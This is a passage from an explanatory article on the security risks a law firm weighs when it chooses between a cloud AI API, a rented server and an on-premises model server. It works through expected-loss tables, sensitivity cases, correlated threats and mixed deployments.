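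CVSS scores also can't be added or converted into money. Two flaws that score 5 aren't equivalent to one that scores 10, and the difference between 5.0 and 6.4 in the impersonation example doesn't show how much the firm should spend to avoid the higher score.

Scoring systems can also disagree. Moia and colleagues rate the theft of API keys as medium (5.8) with CVSS but critical with the OWASP Risk Rating, which also considers the attacker's motive. OWASP's labels can be misleading too. One threat scores 5.8 out of 9 for both likelihood and impact, and another scores 6.5 for likelihood and 3.8 for impact. The product of the two scores is about 34 for the first threat and 25 for the second, but the second gets the higher label because its likelihood just reaches the "high" band.

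For the firm's purposes, CVSS fails most clearly on insider threats. Moia and colleagues consider these more likely in a third party's data centre than on a company's own premises, but CVSS gives both the same score because it doesn't account for the extra people in the data centre. CVSS is still useful for deciding which of two patches to install first.

### One firm and three options

Suppose the law firm has 200 people and is choosing between a provider's API, an open model on a rented server, and a server on its premises behind a new VPN. The loss from ransomware is At-Bay's average for law firms, rounded to $420,000. All the other inputs below are invented, including the $500,000 loss from a leak of client contracts. Each cell is the number of events per year times the chance of success times the loss per event.

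| Threat | Provider's API | Rented server | Server on the premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential runs up a bill | 0.2 × 50% × $6,000 = $600 | 0.1 × 50% × $20,000 = $1,000 | none |
| Infected laptop leaks contracts | 1 × 5% × $500,000 = $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Attack on the firm's inference server | none | 2 × 2% × $500,000 = $20,000 | 2 × 0.2% × $500,000 = $2,000 |
| Leak at the provider or cloud company | 0.1 × 20% × $500,000 = $10,000 | 0.02 × 10% × $500,000 = $1,000 | none |
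| Legal demand to that company | 0.05 × 20% × $200,000 = $2,000 | 0.05 × 5% × $200,000 = $500 | none |
| Ransomware through the VPN | none | none | 2 × 2% × $420,000 = $16,800 |
| Dishonest or careless employee | 0.1 × 10% × $500,000 = $5,000 | 0.1 × 20% × $500,000 = $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Theft of the server | none | none | 0.02 × 10% × $500,000 = $1,000 |
| Outages | 6 × 50% × $1,000 = $3,000 | 4 × 50% × $2,000 = $4,000 | 2 × 50% × $10,000 = $10,000 |
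| Total | $45,600 | $61,500 | $64,800 |

The API has the lowest expected loss. The other two differ by only 5%, which is meaningless when some of the guesses could be wrong by a factor of ten.

The inputs for the two self-run servers include two serious flaws in the inference software each year and a 2% chance that someone uses one of them against the rented server before the firm installs the fix. The office server is safer because an attacker must also get onto the firm's network, and the assumed chance of that is 10%.

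The infected laptop is the largest risk with the API and the on-premises server. It costs the firm the same under all three options, so changing the deployment would not reduce that loss. Halving the risk would reduce the firm's losses by $12,500 a year, which is more than the firm would save by eliminating every leak at the API provider.

The legal risk comes from stored data. A provider that keeps prompts for 30 days can be ordered to hand them over or to keep them longer. In 2025, for example, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in *The New York Times*'s copyright case. Zero data retention reduces this risk because there is less to hand over. If the data exists only in the firm's office, anyone seeking it has to demand it from the firm, which can contest the demand and claim legal privilege.

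Employees are a bigger risk on the firm's own servers because its administrators can read every team's prompts in the logs. A burglar who steals the office server can also read those logs, unless the firm has encrypted the disk and kept the key elsewhere. Because of this encryption, the table lists only a 10% chance that a theft exposes contracts.

Outages are rarer in the office but last longer, since a small firm may have to wait days for a replacement graphics card. A cloud provider can retire a model the firm depends on, whereas a downloaded model keeps working. However, the developers of an open model may stop maintaining it, so NCSC-IE recommends a plan for replacing it quickly.

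### What changes the ranking

The next table changes a few inputs and leaves the rest alone.

| Inputs | Provider's API | Rented server | Server on the premises | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. As above | $45,600 | $61,500 | $64,800 | API |
| B. No spending cap | $75,000 | $61,500 | $64,800 | rented server |
| C. No cap, and the rented server misses updates | $75,000 | $241,500 | $64,800 | premises |
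| D. The firm already runs the VPN | $45,600 | $61,500 | $48,000 | API |
| E. As D, and leaks at the provider are three times as likely to include the firm's contracts | $65,600 | $61,500 | $48,000 | premises |
| F. As E, and someone accidentally exposes the office server | $65,600 | $61,500 | $98,000 | rented server |

For an API account without a spending cap, the example assumes that a thief spends $100,000 a day for three days, as fast as in some of Google's cases. This moves the API from first to last in the ranking. At $18,000 a day, the API's total would rise only to $50,400, and it would stay first. It falls behind the rented server at about $55,000 a day. A firm can check its account's quota to see whether a thief could spend that much.

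Missed updates have the largest effect. If nobody patches the rented server promptly and the chance of a successful attack on each flaw rises from 2% to 20%, the expected loss grows by $180,000 a year.

If the firm already has a VPN so that staff can reach their files, it faces the same ransomware risk whichever option it chooses. That risk shouldn't count against the office server, so row D leaves it out. The comparison should either leave out losses that the choice wouldn't change or add them to every option.

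Row F assumes that once every ten years someone exposes the office server and the firm's document search tool to the internet, and that a stranger finds the contracts every time. This adds $50,000 a year. If only the model were exposed and the chance of losing the contracts were 20%, it would add $10,000 a year, and the office server would still rank first.

The calculation also omits the cost of the work that keeps these chances low. Suppose each of the firm's own servers needs 30 working days of patching and monitoring a year, at $600 a day. That $18,000 is well spent if it prevents $180,000 in losses from missed updates. But adding it to each server's total gives the API the lowest total in all six rows, though by only $400 in row E. A full budget would also include the API's usage fees and the cost of renting or buying a server, which could easily outweigh these differences.

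Thirty days a year is not enough for monitoring at night. At-Bay found that 60% of the victims of Akira, the most common ransomware group in its 2025 claims, already had leading software for detecting attacks on their computers. The only victims that avoided full encryption combined such software with round-the-clock monitoring by people. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs, so a 200-person firm would normally have to buy the monitoring as a service.

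### Threats with a common cause

Risks listed in separate rows of the table can occur together. One infected laptop could give an attacker the API key, a lawyer's session cookie, the VPN login and the contracts at once.

The firm can still add up the averages, as long as it counts each loss once. If a ransomware claim already includes the cost of stolen contracts, for example, adding another $500,000 for them would overstate the loss.

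A common cause makes it more likely that several losses fall in the same year. In the premises example, a leak through a laptop has a 5% chance each year, and ransomware through the VPN has about a 4% chance. If they were independent, both would happen in the same year about once in 500 years. If every VPN break-in began with an infected laptop that also leaked contracts, both would happen about once in 25 years, at a cost of $920,000. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but the firm needs much more insurance or savings in the second.

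Treating defences as independent is a more serious mistake because it makes the expected loss itself too low. In the table, an attack on the office server has a 0.2% chance of success per flaw, which is the 10% chance of being on the network multiplied by the 2% chance of exploiting the flaw in time. If malware on a laptop can always use the VPN, the attacker is already on the network and the chance is 2%. The expected loss in that row rises from $2,000 to $20,000, and the office server's total rises to $82,800.

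A single weakness can also lead to break-ins at many firms. According to At-Bay, one in three ransomware claims in 2025 started with equipment from one manufacturer, SonicWall. Attackers scanned for the devices and broke in wherever they found them, so small firms had the same weakness as large firms with the same VPN. A shared cloud provider creates this risk on a larger scale, since one break-in can expose thousands of customers.

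To find common causes, the firm can list every row that would be affected by the failure of each laptop, administrator account, supplier and building. The best defences prevent one failure from affecting several rows. For instance, a VPN login that needs a physical security key stops a thief who has only copied the password, although malware may still use a connection the lawyer has already opened.

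### Mixed deployments

Many firms will want to process confidential contracts on a local model and use a cloud provider for harder questions or busy days. Moia and colleagues advise such firms to consider the threats to both systems. Adding the two sets of risks together doesn't give the total risk, because some risks are shared and one system can take over if the other fails.

Suppose the firm uses the office server for everything and sends contracts to the API whenever that server is down. The laptop, at $25,000, and the risk from employees, at $10,000, still count once each. The API key, provider leaks and legal demands add $12,600, and the server's own risks, including the VPN, add $19,800. The total is $67,400, more than for either system alone, even if the fallback prevents every outage.

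If the firm never sends confidential contracts to the provider, it avoids the $12,000 from provider leaks and legal demands but takes on the $10,000 from outages again. The total falls to $65,400, which is only $600 more than for the office server alone, and that $600 is for the API key. The two policies cost almost the same, so a firm should choose mainly by whether it fears leaks or delays more.

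The stricter policy works only if the software enforces it. Many gateways retry a failed request with another model, which would send the contract to the provider when the office server fails. The firm should make confidential requests fail with an error instead, and should not give the program that handles them a provider key. A lawyer in a hurry may still paste the contract into a public chatbot, so the local service has to be good enough that people want to use it.

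An agent can turn a local system into a mixed one without anyone deciding to do so, since it may search the web or open a cloud mailbox. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (NCSC-NZ, 2026), written jointly by several countries' agencies, covers such systems. For each tool an agent can use, the firm should add an entry point to its list and work out which data could leave through it.

A rented server also combines cloud and local risks, because the firm runs its own inference software on the cloud company's hardware. In the example, attested hardware would reduce the $1,000 risk of a leak at the cloud company but would do little about the $20,000 risk from flaws in the firm's software.

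### The provider's security team or the firm's own server

The argument for the provider is that security takes continuous work, which a large company can spread over many customers. At-Bay found that in 2024, businesses that managed a VPN on their premises were nearly four times as likely to suffer ransomware as those with a cloud VPN or none. This matters for the third option because the VPN meant to protect the office server can also let attackers in. In 2025, VPNs were the entry point for 73% of At-Bay's ransomware claims.

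Moving a VPN to the cloud may reduce a firm's risk by less than the fourfold difference suggests. Businesses with their own VPN devices may also have older computers or fewer security staff, and the comparison group includes businesses that had no remote access to attack. The evidence covers VPNs rather than AI servers, but it gives some reason to doubt that small organisations maintain such equipment well. At-Bay reports that companies with under $25 million in revenue are less likely to have dedicated security specialists. Their average claim rose 26% in 2025, to $180,000.

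The NCSC's advice supports the same conclusion. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* reports that the agency urges organisations to install updates quickly and expose fewer systems to the internet. A firm that uses an API has no inference server to expose or update.

The case for keeping data in-house is that doing so removes some risks completely, whereas a contract with a provider can only reduce them. For example, the thefts from Drift and from three of OpenRouter's suppliers happened on servers that the affected customers could not inspect or patch.

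Insurance data partly supports this argument. In 2025, 14% of At-Bay's claims began with a customer's supplier or client, at an average of $145,000, and the insurer considers such incidents "virtually impossible to prevent". Remote access was the starting point for 24% of claims, at an average of $433,000. Attacks through customers' own remote access therefore cost about five times as much in total as those through suppliers or clients. These claims involve suppliers of every kind, and they may not include a law firm's losses when clients leave after a leak.

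The formula doesn't account for whether the firm could survive a loss, which may be the strongest argument for running its own server. A 1% chance of losing $5 million has the same expected value as a certain loss of $50,000, but only the first could put the firm out of business. A firm that can't survive a particular leak may reasonably pay more to avoid it than the expected loss suggests. This favours the office server only if it makes that leak less likely. In the example, the yearly chance of a contract leak falls only from 8% with the API to 7.6% with the office server, because laptops and employees cause most of the leaks under either option.

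With these inputs, a firm that has nobody to patch and monitor a server should choose the API, set a spending cap and ask for zero data retention. A firm that already maintains its VPN and servers well has a much better case for running the model itself. If a client forbids the firm to send its documents to another company, the firm can't use the API for that client's work, whatever the table shows. It must either run its own server properly or review those contracts without AI.
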